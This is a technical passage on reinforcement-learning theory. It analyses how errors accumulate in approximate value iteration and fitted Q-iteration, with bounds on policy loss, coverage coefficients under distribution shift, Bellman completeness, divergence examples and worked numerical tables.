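*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) concludes from a similar result for a related family of algorithms that, when samples or computing time are limited, it is better to use more of them in the later iterations. An offline method that splits its data among rounds could follow this advice. If a round with n samples has an error of c/√n, the weighted sum is smallest when a round j steps before the end gets a share proportional to γ^(2j/3). For N samples, 66 rounds and γ = 0.9, this lowers the sum from about 81c/√N with equal shares to about 56c/√N. If reusing all N samples in every round did not enlarge the individual errors, the sum would be about 10c/√N, so better allocation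 removes only part of the error that splitting adds.

The series adds the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs. With one state and one action, the maximum has no effect, and the error is exactly the initial error times γ^K plus the weighted sum of the signed eₖ, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. Over many iterations at γ = 0.9, a constant error ε builds up to 10ε, while errors that alternate between ε and −ε leave about 0.53ε. Independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation ε leave a standard deviation of ε/√(1−γ²), or about 2.3ε. At γ = 0.99, the three figures are 100ε, 0.50ε and 7.1ε. With several actions, errors cancel less completely even with fresh data, because each round takes a maximum over noisy estimates before the next round's errors can offset them.

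In the one-state example, every round makes an error of 0.5 on b and none on a. The initial error is 6, so the series gives 6 × 0.9^K + 5 × (1 − 0.9^K), which tends to 5. The estimated state value satisfies

V̂ₖ₊₁ − 6 = 0.9·(V̂ₖ − 6) + 0.4.

The error raises the maximum by only 0.4, because the maximum switches to an action whose true value is 0.1 lower. Solving this recursion gives V̂_K − 6 = 4 − 10 × 0.9^K. The initial error is negative and the accumulated error is positive, so they nearly cancel around the ninth round, bringing the estimate close to the true value. A bound on the sizes of the errors cannot reflect this cancellation because it ignores their signs.

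The series holds for any sequence of Q-functions, but it doesn't prevent divergence, because the errors can grow along with the estimates. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) therefore separates consistency, meaning how well the approximation step can represent the true function, from stability, meaning how much that step amplifies existing errors. If the approximation step stretches distances by a factor Λ above 1, and nothing else shrinks them, the error can grow as Λ^K. With discounting, one round multiplies the distance to Q⋆ by at most γΛ, and the bound on the total error is the approximation error at Q⋆ divided by 1 − γΛ. At γ = 0.9, a 5% stretch raises the factor multiplying the approximation error from 10 to about 18. Above about 11%, γΛ exceeds 1 and the argument gives no bound.

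### From value error to policy loss

The earlier bound on the loss from acting greedily on a wrong Q-function has a short formal proof, which the notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give for costs in place of rewards. Let α = ‖Q̂ − Q⋆‖, let π be the greedy policy of Q̂, and let L be the largest value of V⋆(s) − V^π(s) over all states. In state s, write a for the action of π and a⋆ for the optimal action. Then

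V⋆(s) − V^π(s) = [Q⋆(s,a⋆) − Q⋆(s,a)] + [Q⋆(s,a) − Q^π(s,a)].

The first bracket is the cost of one wrong choice, which is at most 2α because each of the two estimates is off by at most α. In the second bracket both functions take the same action and receive the same reward, so they differ only through what happens from the next state on. That difference is γ times an average of V⋆(s′) − V^π(s′), and is at most γL. Hence L ≤ 2α + γL, and

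L ≤ 2α/(1−γ).

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened an earlier bound of this kind by Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning. Combining it with the series gives, for the greedy policy of Q̂_K,

suboptimality ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)² + 2γ^K·D/(1−γ).

One factor of the horizon comes from errors that build up while the method computes values, and the other from wrong choices the policy repeats while acting. The table shows the limit for many rounds when ε = 0.01.

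| γ | Highest possible return | Limit on value error | Limit on policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 200 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 at γ = 0.99, so a bound of 200 is uninformative. In general, the bound is informative only if ε is below (1−γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The values are also ten times larger at γ = 0.99, so the error relative to them has to be a hundred times smaller.

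In many problems, the loss is smaller than this. The proof shows that the policy never picks an action more than 2α worse than the best, so the greedy policy is optimal if the gap between the best action and the next is larger than 2α in every state. Farahmand and colleagues instead make an assumption about how common small gaps are. For problems with two actions, they assume that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ for constants c and ζ. A mistake then requires a gap of at most 2α and loses at most 2α, so the average loss per decision is at most c·(2α)^(1+ζ). With ζ = 1, halving the value error cuts this bound to a quarter. In the one-state example, the gap between Q⋆(a) and Q⋆(b) is only 0.1, so the greedy policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if α is below 0.05.

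### A fixed number of steps

In a task with H steps and no discounting, the agent has a separate Q-function for each step and computes them backwards from the last step. The estimate for step h is the exact update of the estimate for step h+1, plus an error of at most ε. Without discounting, the update neither shrinks nor enlarges the errors carried back from later steps. The bound therefore counts each of them in full, and the value error at step h is at most (H−h+1)ε. At the first step the bound is Hε, where H replaces the factor 1/(1−γ) from the discounted case.

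Charging the policy twice the value error at each step would allow a loss of H(H+1)ε, which again contains the horizon twice. A more careful proof saves one factor. Let V̂ₕ be the highest estimate at step h, and let π take the greedy action at every step. The loss at the first step splits into

V⋆₁ − V^π₁ = (V⋆₁ − V̂₁) + (V̂₁ − V^π₁).

The first difference is at most Hε by the bound on value error. In the second, V̂ₕ and V^πₕ are evaluated at the same action at step h, so their difference is the error eₕ plus the average difference at the next step. Adding the errors over H steps gives at most Hε. The total loss is therefore at most 2Hε. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.2 when H = 10 and 2 when H = 100, where the maximum values are 10 and 100 respectively.

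No smaller constant is possible in general. For example, an agent might choose once, at the start, between two corridors of the same length whose true returns differ by 2Hε. If the error at each step lowers the estimate by ε in the better corridor and raises it by ε in the worse one, the two estimated returns are equal, and an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way gets 2Hε less return.

The same truncation occurs when a method updates all H steps together in repeated rounds. As *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) points out, each transition uses up one step of the remaining horizon, so an error more than H rounds old can no longer affect the result. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) considers tasks that end on reaching a goal, with neither a discount nor a fixed number of steps to limit the accumulation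 in advance. How long errors add up then depends on how long the implemented policy takes to finish.

### When the discounted bound is tight

The finite-horizon proof works because the policy follows the same sequence of greedy choices that the estimates reflect. In the usual discounted method, Q̂_K reflects the greedy policies of many earlier rounds, but the agent repeats only the last one forever. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this mismatch can actually introduce the second horizon factor, using an example that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had devised for a different algorithm.

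The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 leads to itself with no reward. In every other state i the agent can move down to i−1 for no reward, or stay and receive the negative reward

rᵢ = −2ε·(γ + γ² + … + γ^(i−1)).

Moving is always optimal, and every state has an optimal value of 0. The method starts from these values. In round k, counting from 1, the error is −ε at state k, +ε at state k+1, and 0 elsewhere.

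Suppose γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. After the first round, state 1 has an estimated value of −0.01 and state 2 has an estimated value of 0.01. In state 2, moving has an estimated value of 0.9 × (−0.01) = −0.009. Staying gives a reward of −0.018 and has the same estimated value, −0.018 + 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.009. If the greedy policy breaks the tie by staying, it receives −0.018 at every step, for a total discounted loss of 0.18.

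The exact update in the second round carries the two errors up the chain, to −0.009 at state 2 and 0.009 at state 3. The new errors fall on the same two states and enlarge them to −0.019 and 0.019. There is now a tie in state 3, where staying costs 0.0342 per step. Each round repeats the pattern one state higher up. The cost of staying approaches 2γε/(1−γ) = 0.18 per step, and the loss approaches

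2γε/(1−γ)² = 1.8.

This equals the upper bound for methods that estimate state values, which has the extra γ mentioned earlier. Adding 1 to every reward puts the rewards in the usual range from 0 to 1 without changing how the actions compare. At γ = 0.99 with the same ε, the penalty for staying would approach 1.98 per step, so the rewards would no longer fit in that range.

*Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extended the construction to algorithms that evaluate each policy for several steps before improving it. Its example meets the bound with equality at every iteration, and the bound does not depend on the number of evaluation steps.

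This settles the worst case, but the example is a delicate one. The errors have to move to new states every round, reinforce what earlier errors left behind, and end in a tie that goes the wrong way. Offline Q-learning with a table behaves differently, because its errors settle down along with its estimates. Suppose that the iteration has reached a Q-function with

Q̂ = TQ̂ + e, where ‖e‖ ≤ ε.

Its distance from Q⋆ is at most ε/(1−γ), by the usual argument. Now compare Q̂ with the true Q-function of its own greedy policy π. The maximum in TQ̂ is attained by π, so Q̂ − Q^π equals e plus γ times the average of the same difference at the next pair. Its size is therefore at most ε/(1−γ) as well. Writing V̂ for the highest value of Q̂ in each state,

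V⋆ − V^π = (V⋆ − V̂) + (V̂ − V^π) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

A method that converges to a fixed point thus loses only one horizon factor. Here e is the error T̂ makes at its own fixed point. That fixed point depends on the data, so a proof still needs one of the arguments for reused samples. In the one-state example, the policy that always plays b has a predicted value of 10 and a true value of 5. The difference of 5 equals the error of 0.5 times the horizon of 10. The predicted value is also 4 above the optimal value, so the actual loss is 5 − 4 = 1. Regression with a neural network need not converge to a fixed point, so the quadratic bound may be the only one available for it.

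### Policies that change over time

Scherrer and Lesner also found a way to remove the extra factor when the iteration does not settle. Their method runs the same iteration but keeps the greedy policies of the last m rounds. The agent takes its first action from the newest policy, its second from the one before, and so on back to the oldest, then starts again from the newest. The combined policy is non-stationary, meaning its action depends on the time step as well as the state.

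For the proof, let vₖ = Tvₖ₋₁ + eₖ be the estimated state values, with every error at most ε, and let w be the true value of the looping policy after K rounds. The estimate Tv_(K−1) comes from following the same m policies in the same order and then assuming the value v_(K−m). The true value w comes from following them and then starting the loop again at value w. Subtracting one from the other leaves the later errors and a discounted difference at the end:

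‖Tv_(K−1) − w‖ ≤ γ^m·‖v_(K−m) − w‖ + (γ + … + γ^(m−1))·ε.

The series limits the distance from V⋆ to both Tv_(K−1) and v_(K−m). If L is now the largest loss of the looping policy, and D the initial error in the state values, the triangle inequality gives

L ≤ γ^m·L + 2γ^K·D + 2ε·(γ−γ^K)/(1−γ).

Moving γ^m·L to the left and dividing,

L ≤ 2/(1−γ^m) · [ε·(γ−γ^K)/(1−γ) + γ^K·D].

When m = 1, this is the ordinary bound, and the term 1−γ^m gives its second horizon factor. A longer loop (larger m) brings that term closer to 1. The limits below are for ε = 0.01 after many iterations.

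| Policies in the loop | Limit on loss, γ = 0.9 | Limit on loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 198 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| all | 0.18 | 1.98 |

Looping through about 1/(1−γ) policies gives most of the gain. Lesner and Scherrer show that the loss is then below 3.164·γε/(1−γ) plus the starting term, and that the bound for each loop length is again tight.

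A changing policy can help even though some stationary policy is always optimal. Lesner and Scherrer explain this by cutting the problem off after T steps and solving it backwards, which gives a different policy for each step. The loss is at most 2ε(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) plus the value of the ignored rewards, which is at most γ^T/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, reducing that second term to 0.01 takes 917 steps, and so 917 policies, for a total bound of about 2. A loop of 100 policies has a bound of 3.1 but needs much less memory. Earlier work had used non-stationary policies in this way only for finite horizons, according to *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which introduced the looping version.

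The technique changes only the output, so it needs no more data, which suits offline learning. But the agent has to store m Q-functions, which could mean a hundred neural networks at γ = 0.99. The technique also can't correct an error that repeats from round to round. In the one-state example, every round's greedy policy plays b, so a loop over any number of these policies also plays b and still loses 1.

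### Averaging errors instead of adding their sizes

Loops remove a horizon factor but still charge for the size of every error. An update that limits how far the policy can change in one round allows errors of opposite sign to cancel. Its usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two policies in a given state is KL(π‖π′) = Σ over a of π(a)·log(π(a)/π′(a)). It is zero if they agree and grows as they move apart. In each round, the new policy πₖ₊₁ maximises

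Σ over a of π(a|s)·Q̂ₖ(s,a) − λ·KL(π‖πₖ),

where λ sets the strength of the restraint, and this maximum replaces max Q̂ₖ in the next target. *Leverage the Average* (2020) shows that such an update implicitly averages the Q-functions of all past rounds. In the maximum norm, the loss of its policy is at most 2/(1−γ) times the norm of the average error, plus a term that fades with the number of rounds.

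A short derivation shows where the average comes from. The maximising policy multiplies each πₖ(a|s) by exp(Q̂ₖ(s,a)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Starting from a uniform policy and Q̂₀ = 0, the policy after several rounds is therefore proportional to exp(Sₖ/λ), where Sₖ is the sum Q̂₀ + … + Q̂ₖ₋₁. Define

Fₖ(s) = λ·log( (1/A)·Σ over a of exp(Sₖ(s,a)/λ) ),

which lies between the highest Sₖ(s,a) minus λ·log A and the highest Sₖ(s,a) itself. The maximum attained in round k works out as Fₖ₊₁ − Fₖ. The update is then

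Q̂ₖ₊₁ = r + γ·E[Fₖ₊₁(s′) − Fₖ(s′)] + eₖ.

Adding these equations for k = 0 to K−1 cancels every F except the last. Dividing by K gives an equation for the average Q̄ of Q̂₁ to Q̂_K:

Q̄ = r + γ·E[F_K(s′)]/K + ē,

where ē is the average of the signed errors. If no estimate exceeds M in size, F_K/K differs from the highest Q̄ in each state by at most (M + λ·log A)/K. So Q̄ almost satisfies the Bellman equation, with an error of ē plus a small remainder. The result for a settled Q-function applies, and the greedy policy of Q̄ loses at most

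2/(1−γ) · [‖ē‖ + γ(M + λ·log A)/K].

The policy that the method actually returns is a slightly softened version of this one and loses at most λ·log A/((1−γ)K) more.

The errors are summed before the method takes a maximum over actions, so they can cancel without the upward bias that the maximum otherwise adds. If the errors alternate between ε and −ε, their average over K rounds is at most ε/K. If they are independent with mean zero, their average shrinks as 1/√K. The standard bound for the alternating errors is 2ε/(1−γ)², regardless of the number of rounds.

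The tradeoff is that the effect of the starting point takes longer to fade. With γ = 0.9, ten actions, λ = 1 and M = 10, the remainder in the bound for the greedy policy is about 221/K, so it takes over 2,200 rounds to fall below 0.1, compared with 73 rounds for the starting term of the ordinary bound.

On a fixed dataset, errors from different rounds may cancel very little. In the one-state example, the error on b is 0.5 in every round, so the average error is also 0.5. The sum of the estimates therefore favours b, and the policy converges to b. The only remaining benefit is the saved horizon factor, which a table that converges already has.

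Splitting the data among K rounds makes the errors independent, but each round then has 1/K of the samples, so its error is √K times as large. Averaging the K errors cancels this factor, so splitting increases the average error only slightly for well-sampled state-action pairs.

The theorem also assumes bounded Q-functions and an exact policy step. The exact step is easy with a table, which can store the running sum, but a neural network has to approximate it, which adds an error not included in ē. Adding an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, replaces the plain average with a moving average that gives older rounds less and less weight. The bound in *Leverage the Average* then becomes quadratic in the horizon again.

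All the maximum-norm bounds, including those for looping policies, require the error to be small at every state-action pair. Lesner and Scherrer call this a practical limitation because regression controls only an average error under the data distribution. They also give an averaged version similar to Munos's bounds.

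## Error under distribution shift

Because fitted Q-iteration minimises the squared error over the whole dataset, a state-action pair that makes up a small share of the data has little influence on the fit. The error there can be large while the average stays small. Let μ(s,a) be the probability that a transition in the data starts from (s,a). The average that regression controls is the root-mean-square error

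‖e‖_μ = √( Σ μ(s,a)·e(s,a)² ).

In the one-state example, the only error is 0.5, at b, which has one of the 101 samples. The root-mean-square error is therefore 0.5/√101, or about 0.05, a tenth of the largest error. In general, if the root-mean-square error is ε, the error at a single pair (s,a) can be as large as ε/√μ(s,a). In a continuous state space, a single pair usually has probability zero, so the root-mean-square error does not limit the error at that pair.

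A large error at a rare state-action pair does no harm if no relevant policy visits that pair. A useful bound therefore has to account for which policies visit the pairs where errors occur.

### How past errors reach the final estimate

For any function h of state-action pairs, let (P⋆h)(s,a) be the expected value of h at the next pair when the environment moves from (s,a) to s′ and the optimal policy π⋆ chooses the action at s′. Let (Pₖh)(s,a) be the same expected value when πₖ, the greedy policy of Q̂ₖ, chooses the action instead.

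The updates TQ̂ₖ and TQ⋆ both take a maximum over next actions. The policy πₖ attains it for Q̂ₖ, and π⋆ attains it for Q⋆. If π⋆ chooses the next action in both updates, TQ⋆ stays the same and TQ̂ₖ can only fall. If πₖ chooses in both, TQ̂ₖ stays the same and TQ⋆ can only fall. Subtracting one update from the other in each case, and adding the per-iteration error eₖ, gives

γP⋆(Q̂ₖ − Q⋆) + eₖ ≤ Q̂ₖ₊₁ − Q⋆ ≤ γPₖ(Q̂ₖ − Q⋆) + eₖ.

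Averages preserve inequalities, so both sides can be applied round after round. Leaving out the starting error, which fades as γ^K, the result after K rounds is

Q̂_K − Q⋆ ≥ Σ γ^(K−1−k) · (P⋆)^(K−1−k) eₖ,

Q̂_K − Q⋆ ≤ Σ γ^(K−1−k) · P_(K−1) ⋯ P_(k+1) eₖ,

where the sums run from k = 0 to K−1. The size of the total error is at most the sum of the two limits taken in absolute value:

|Q̂_K − Q⋆| ≤ γ^K·[(P⋆)^K + P_(K−1)⋯P₀]·|Q̂₀ − Q⋆| + Σ γ^(K−1−k)·[(P⋆)^(K−1−k) + P_(K−1)⋯P_(k+1)]·|eₖ|.

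This is the pointwise propagation lemma that Munos proved in 2007 and Haußmann and colleagues restate. The errors still have the weights of the geometric series, but each is now also weighted by how likely a particular policy is to reach the state-action pair where it occurs.

The two one-sided bounds are more informative than their sum. The first limits how far the final estimate can fall below Q⋆ and depends only on errors along the optimal policy's path. The second limits how far the estimate can rise above Q⋆ and depends on errors along the paths of the greedy policies, which tend to go where the estimates are too high. In the one-state example, π⋆ always plays a, where there is no error, while every greedy policy plays b. In the limit, the lemma places the error of Q̂(a) between 0 and 4.5 and the error of Q̂(b) between 0.5 and 5. The actual errors are 3.6 and 4.1.

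The loss of the final policy π̂ involves one more stretch of travel, because the agent follows π̂ before it meets the states where Q̂_K is wrong. Summing over that stretch gives the value errors a total weight of 2/(1−γ), and the two terms of the lemma double it. If the agent starts from a state drawn from a distribution ρ, the result is

average loss ≤ 4/(1−γ) · Σ γ^(K−1−k)·E_k|eₖ| + 4γ^K·D/(1−γ),

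where D is again the largest initial error and E_k is an average over state-action pairs. To draw a pair from the distribution behind E_k, follow π̂ for a random number of steps and let π̂ or π⋆ choose the last action. Then take K−1−k more steps, either all with π⋆ or with the greedy policies in order from π_(K−1) back to π_(k+1). If every error is at most ε everywhere, the first term is at most 4ε/(1−γ)². That is twice the earlier maximum-norm bound, because the argument adds the limits on over- and underestimation where the earlier one used only the larger.

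### Changing to the data distribution

Regression limits the average of e² under μ, but the bound on the loss contains the average of |e| under some other distribution ν. Let w = ν/μ be the ratio of the two probabilities at each pair, and suppose it never exceeds C. Then

E_ν|e| = E_μ[w·|e|] ≤ √(E_μ[w²]) · √(E_μ[e²]) ≤ √C · ‖e‖_μ.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because E_μ[w²] = E_ν[w] ≤ C. Distribution shift therefore increases the root-mean-square error by a factor of up to √C, where C is the coverage coefficient.

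No smaller factor works in general. In the one-state example, a policy that always plays b has a ratio of 1/(1/101) = 101. Multiplying the root-mean-square error of 0.05 by √101 gives 0.5, which is exactly the error under this policy.

Fitted Q-iteration cannot know in advance which greedy policies it will produce, so the classical analysis takes the largest ratio over all of them. The all-policy coverage coefficient is the largest value of ν(s,a)/μ(s,a) over all pairs and over every distribution ν that some policy, possibly a changing one, can reach at some step. The single-policy coefficient C⋆ uses only the optimal policy. It compares μ with the discounted share of time that π⋆ spends at each pair,

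d⋆(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(π⋆ is at (s,a) after t steps),

and takes the largest ratio d⋆/μ. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) sets 0/0 to 0 in this definition, so pairs that are absent from both distributions do not count. A pair that π⋆ visits and the data lack makes C⋆ infinite. In the one-state example C⋆ is 101/100 = 1.01, while the all-policy coefficient is 101.

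A coefficient's size also depends on how it counts visits. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers a deterministic chain of states with only one possible policy, which also collected the data. There is therefore no distribution shift, and a coefficient based on discounted visits equals 1. A coefficient that compares the policy's position at a single step with the pooled data is at least 1/(1−γ) on a long enough chain, because the agent is certain to be in one state at that step, while the pooled data are spread over the whole chain. At γ = 0.9, a chain of 22 steps is long enough for this coefficient to be at least 10.

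### A chain in which coverage halves at each step

One example is a corridor of H steps with two actions at each step. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one ends the episode. Only the last correct action earns a reward. The behaviour policy chooses actions uniformly at random.

The policy that always acts correctly reaches step h and takes the correct action there with probability 1, while the random policy does so with probability 1/2^h. The ratio of the first probability to the second therefore doubles at every step and reaches 2^H at step H. The table shows the effect for a dataset of one million random episodes.

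| Steps H | Coverage coefficient 2^H | Factor on the regression error, √(2^H) | Expected number of complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 977 |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 1,024 | 0.95 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 32,768 | 0.0009 |

At H = 20, the dataset has a 39% chance of containing no rewarded episode, in which case no algorithm could tell correct actions from wrong ones without outside knowledge.

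Discounting does not offset this growth at the usual values of γ. An error j steps ahead has a discount weight of γ^j, but the change of measure multiplies it by up to 2^(j/2), so the combined weight can be as large as (γ√2)^j. This bound is about 1.27^j at γ = 0.9, and it shrinks as j grows only if γ is below about 0.71.

The random policy tries both actions equally often, so the exponential growth comes from uneven coverage of the states. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) splits coverage into two factors. One requires every action to have a probability of at least 1/C_A in every state, which a uniform policy satisfies with C_A equal to the number of actions. The other requires that no next state be more than C_S times as likely after some action as it is in the data. In the corridor, C_A is 2, but C_S grows with the length. If the wrong action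 also moved the agent forward but earned less, the data would cover all positions equally and the ratio at each step would be 2. A better behaviour policy also reduces the coefficient. If it acts correctly 90% of the time, the coefficient after 20 steps is (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.

Suppose half of the episodes come from the optimal policy and half from the random one. The single-policy coefficient C⋆ is then below 2 for any H. The all-policy coefficient is 2^(H+1), because some policy acts correctly until the last step and then makes a mistake that the data almost never contain. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) gives this difference as the reason for pessimism, since the all-policy coefficient can be exponentially large in the horizon and a suitable penalty removes the need to cover every policy. Pessimism would not help with the purely random dataset, where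 C⋆ itself is exponential in H.

### The bound for fitted Q-iteration

Putting the change of measure into the bound on the loss, and splitting the per-iteration error into its parts, gives the standard guarantee for fitted Q-iteration without a penalty:

average loss ≤ 4√C/(1−γ)² · (ε_app + ε_samp + ε_opt) + 4γ^K·D/(1−γ).

Here C is the all-policy coefficient, and ε_app, ε_samp and ε_opt are the largest root-mean-square approximation, sampling and optimisation errors across all rounds. Coverage multiplies all three errors, but not the initial term on the right.

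Poorer coverage therefore requires more data to maintain the same bound. If ε_samp falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of transitions that each regression uses, then keeping the bound constant when C quadruples takes four times as many transitions. If ε_samp falls only as n^(−1/4), it takes sixteen times as many.

The constants are too large for the bound to predict a loss in practice. At γ = 0.9 and C = 4, the bound multiplies the regression error by 800, so guaranteeing a loss below 1, when values reach 10, requires a root-mean-square error below 0.00125. In the one-state example the bound is 200, although the actual loss is 1 and no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is useful for how it scales with C, γ and n, but even this scaling can be too pessimistic. Haußmann and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Duan and Wainwright for linear features, in which the loss depends on the square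 of the regression error and so falls as 1/n if the updates and the visited states satisfy certain stability conditions.

### Bellman completeness

The approximation term depends on how well the function class can represent the targets. Since the targets change from round to round, the usual measure covers all of them at once. For a class F of functions, the inherent Bellman error is

ε_B = max over f in F of ( min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖ ).

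For each function f in the class, the inner minimum is the distance from f's exact update to the nearest function in the class. The outer maximum is the largest of these distances. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) uses a slightly more general form of this definition, in which g may come from a second class. Bellman completeness means that ε_B is zero, so the exact update of every function in the class is also in the class.

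Completeness is a much stronger condition than realizability, which requires only that the class contain Q⋆. Adding functions to a class never breaks realizability, but it can break completeness. For example, the class containing only Q⋆ is complete because TQ⋆ = Q⋆, but adding another function g may break completeness unless Tg, T(Tg) and so on are added too. A tabular class is complete because it can represent any function of state and action. A linear class is complete if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features.

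Rawat ran fitted Q-iteration on a standard model of economic growth with 100 states and 50 actions, using the true transitions at every state and action to rule out sampling error and poor coverage. One set of features, built from powers and logarithms of capital, could represent the optimal state values almost exactly but not the Q-function. With these features, the error in the values settled at 1.65, and the policy agreed with the optimal one in 4% of states. Fitted value iteration, which estimates only state values, reached an error of 0.001 with the same features. When Rawat gave fitted Q-iteration features that matched the form of Q⋆, its error fell below 0.0001, so the function class accounts for the difference.

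### When regression undoes the contraction

The iteration can fail to find the true values even when the function class contains them. *Regularized Q-learning* (2022) illustrates this with a small example that it credits to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996). There are two states and no choice of action. Both states lead to the second one, and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero. The function class has a single parameter θ and assigns θ to the first state and 2θ to the second, so θ = 0 gives the true values exactly.

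Suppose that the data contain both states equally often. Whatever the state, the next one has an estimated value of 2θ, so every target is 2γθ. The regression chooses the new parameter θ′ to minimise

(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ′ − 2γθ) + 2·(2θ′ − 2γθ) = 0, or 5θ′ = 6γθ. Each round therefore multiplies the parameter by 6γ/5, so the iteration diverges whenever γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 1.08, and a parameter that starts at θ = 1 grows to about 2.2 after 10 rounds and about 2,200 after 100.

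The usual explanations don't apply here, because there is no sampling noise, the regression is exact, and the coverage coefficient is at most 2. The exact update turns the values (θ, 2θ) into (1.8θ, 1.8θ), which contracts the maximum by a factor of 0.9. The regression then has to fit these two equal targets with one value twice the other. The best fit is (1.08θ, 2.16θ), which increases the maximum by a factor of 1.2 and more than cancels the contraction.

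The function class contains Q⋆ but is not complete, because when θ is nonzero the Bellman backup produces two equal values, which do not have the form (θ, 2θ). The error in fitting them is proportional to θ, so the approximation term in the fitted Q-iteration bound grows with the estimates.

The weights in the regression decide the outcome. If a share p of the data comes from the first state, the same calculation gives a factor of

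2γ(2−p)/(4−3p).

At γ = 0.9, the factor is below 1 when p is less than a third. An agent that starts in the first state spends a discounted share of 0.1 of its time there, and with p = 0.1 the factor is 0.92. At γ = 0.99, p must be below about 0.04 to keep the factor below 1. *TD Convergence* (2023) finds the same pattern in a version of the example with a final state, where some choice of weights always restores convergence, but a larger γ requires less weight on the first state.

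Rawat explains the general principle geometrically, using the evaluation of a fixed policy with linear features. When the data follow the states that the policy itself visits, the Bellman update contracts in the root-mean-square norm that the regression minimises. Least squares is a perpendicular projection in that norm and cannot lengthen the difference between two value functions, so the two steps together contract. When the data come from another policy, as offline data nearly always do, the update contracts in a different norm from the one the regression minimises, and the projection can lengthen a difference by more than the update shrinks it.

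This suggests weighting the regression by how often the target policy visits each state-action pair. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) proves that such weighting gives an error bound proportional to the distance between Q^π and the nearest function in the class, without assuming completeness. The result applies to evaluating a fixed policy. In Q-learning, the greedy policy changes each round, so the appropriate weights would change too.

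Another remedy is to penalise large parameters. Adding ηθ′² to the sum of squares above changes the factor to 6γ/(5+η), which is below 1 at γ = 0.9 for any η above 0.4. The penalty pulls the solution towards zero, which is the correct solution here, but it would usually introduce a bias. *Regularized Q-learning* applies a penalty of this type after each sampled transition, and in its experiments on the two-state problem the method converged faster than three alternatives designed to be stable.

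A restricted function class can also prevent the problem. If the class divides the state-action pairs into fixed groups and gives each group one value, regression averages the targets in each group. An average never exceeds the largest of its terms, so the maximum-norm contraction still holds. Decision trees have this property if their partition stays the same in every round.

Xie and Jiang turned this observation into an algorithm that needs only realizability. For every pair of candidate functions f and f′, the algorithm groups together the state-action pairs on which both functions are nearly constant. It then applies one Bellman update to f, averages the targets within each group, and measures how far the result is from f. It returns the candidate whose largest distance over all comparisons is smallest. When f′ is Q⋆, the groups can represent Q⋆, and Q⋆ is the only function that the averaged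 update leaves unchanged. Comparing a bad candidate with Q⋆ therefore reveals its error.

The guarantee is polynomial but expensive. To lose at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value, with probability 1−δ, the number of samples grows as

C² · log(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴·(1−γ)⁸),

where |F| is the number of candidates. Halving ε takes 16 times as many samples, and doubling the effective horizon takes 256 times as many. Comparing all pairs is impractical for training a network, though it is feasible for choosing among a few finished Q-functions.

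The result also depends on the strict coverage assumption with separate factors for states and actions. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) reports that Foster and co-authors proved in 2022 that realizability and coverage together are not sufficient for efficient offline learning under the more common definition of coverage. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* goes further and calls completeness fundamental to a polynomial guarantee, but Xie and Jiang's result shows that whether completeness is needed depends on how much coverage one assumes.

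### Coverage with continuous actions

The coverage coefficient fails for many control problems. A greedy policy picks one exact action in each state. If the actions are continuous and the behaviour policy adds Gaussian noise, the data contain that action with probability zero, so the ratio is infinite. The single-policy coefficient is also infinite, because the optimal policy picks one exact action too.

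Haußmann and colleagues replace the greedy action, in the proof only, by a random action within a distance σ of it. Take a single action dimension and data whose density over actions is at least c. The ratio in a given state is then at most 1/(2σc), which is finite. In exchange, the error at the exact action may differ from the error nearby. If it changes by at most L per unit of action, the average error under the policy is at most

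√(1/(2σc)) · ‖e‖_μ + Lσ.

A wider window reduces the first term and increases the second. The best width and the resulting bound are both proportional to ‖e‖_μ^(2/3). If the regression error is of order N^(−1/2), the loss falls as N^(−1/3).

Instead of classical coverage, the analysis assumes that the data has a minimum density over states and actions and that the start and transition distributions have a maximum density. Deterministic transitions violate the second assumption, so for them the proof spreads out the state as well. The table gives the rates at example dimensions for a complete function class of moderate size. These rates ignore logarithmic factors and, in the continuous cases, assume that the errors have a bounded slope.

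| Setting | Loss after N transitions | Increase in data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | N^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 1 action dimension | N^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 6 action dimensions | N^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| 12 state and 6 action dimensions, deterministic transitions | N^(−1/20) | about a million times |

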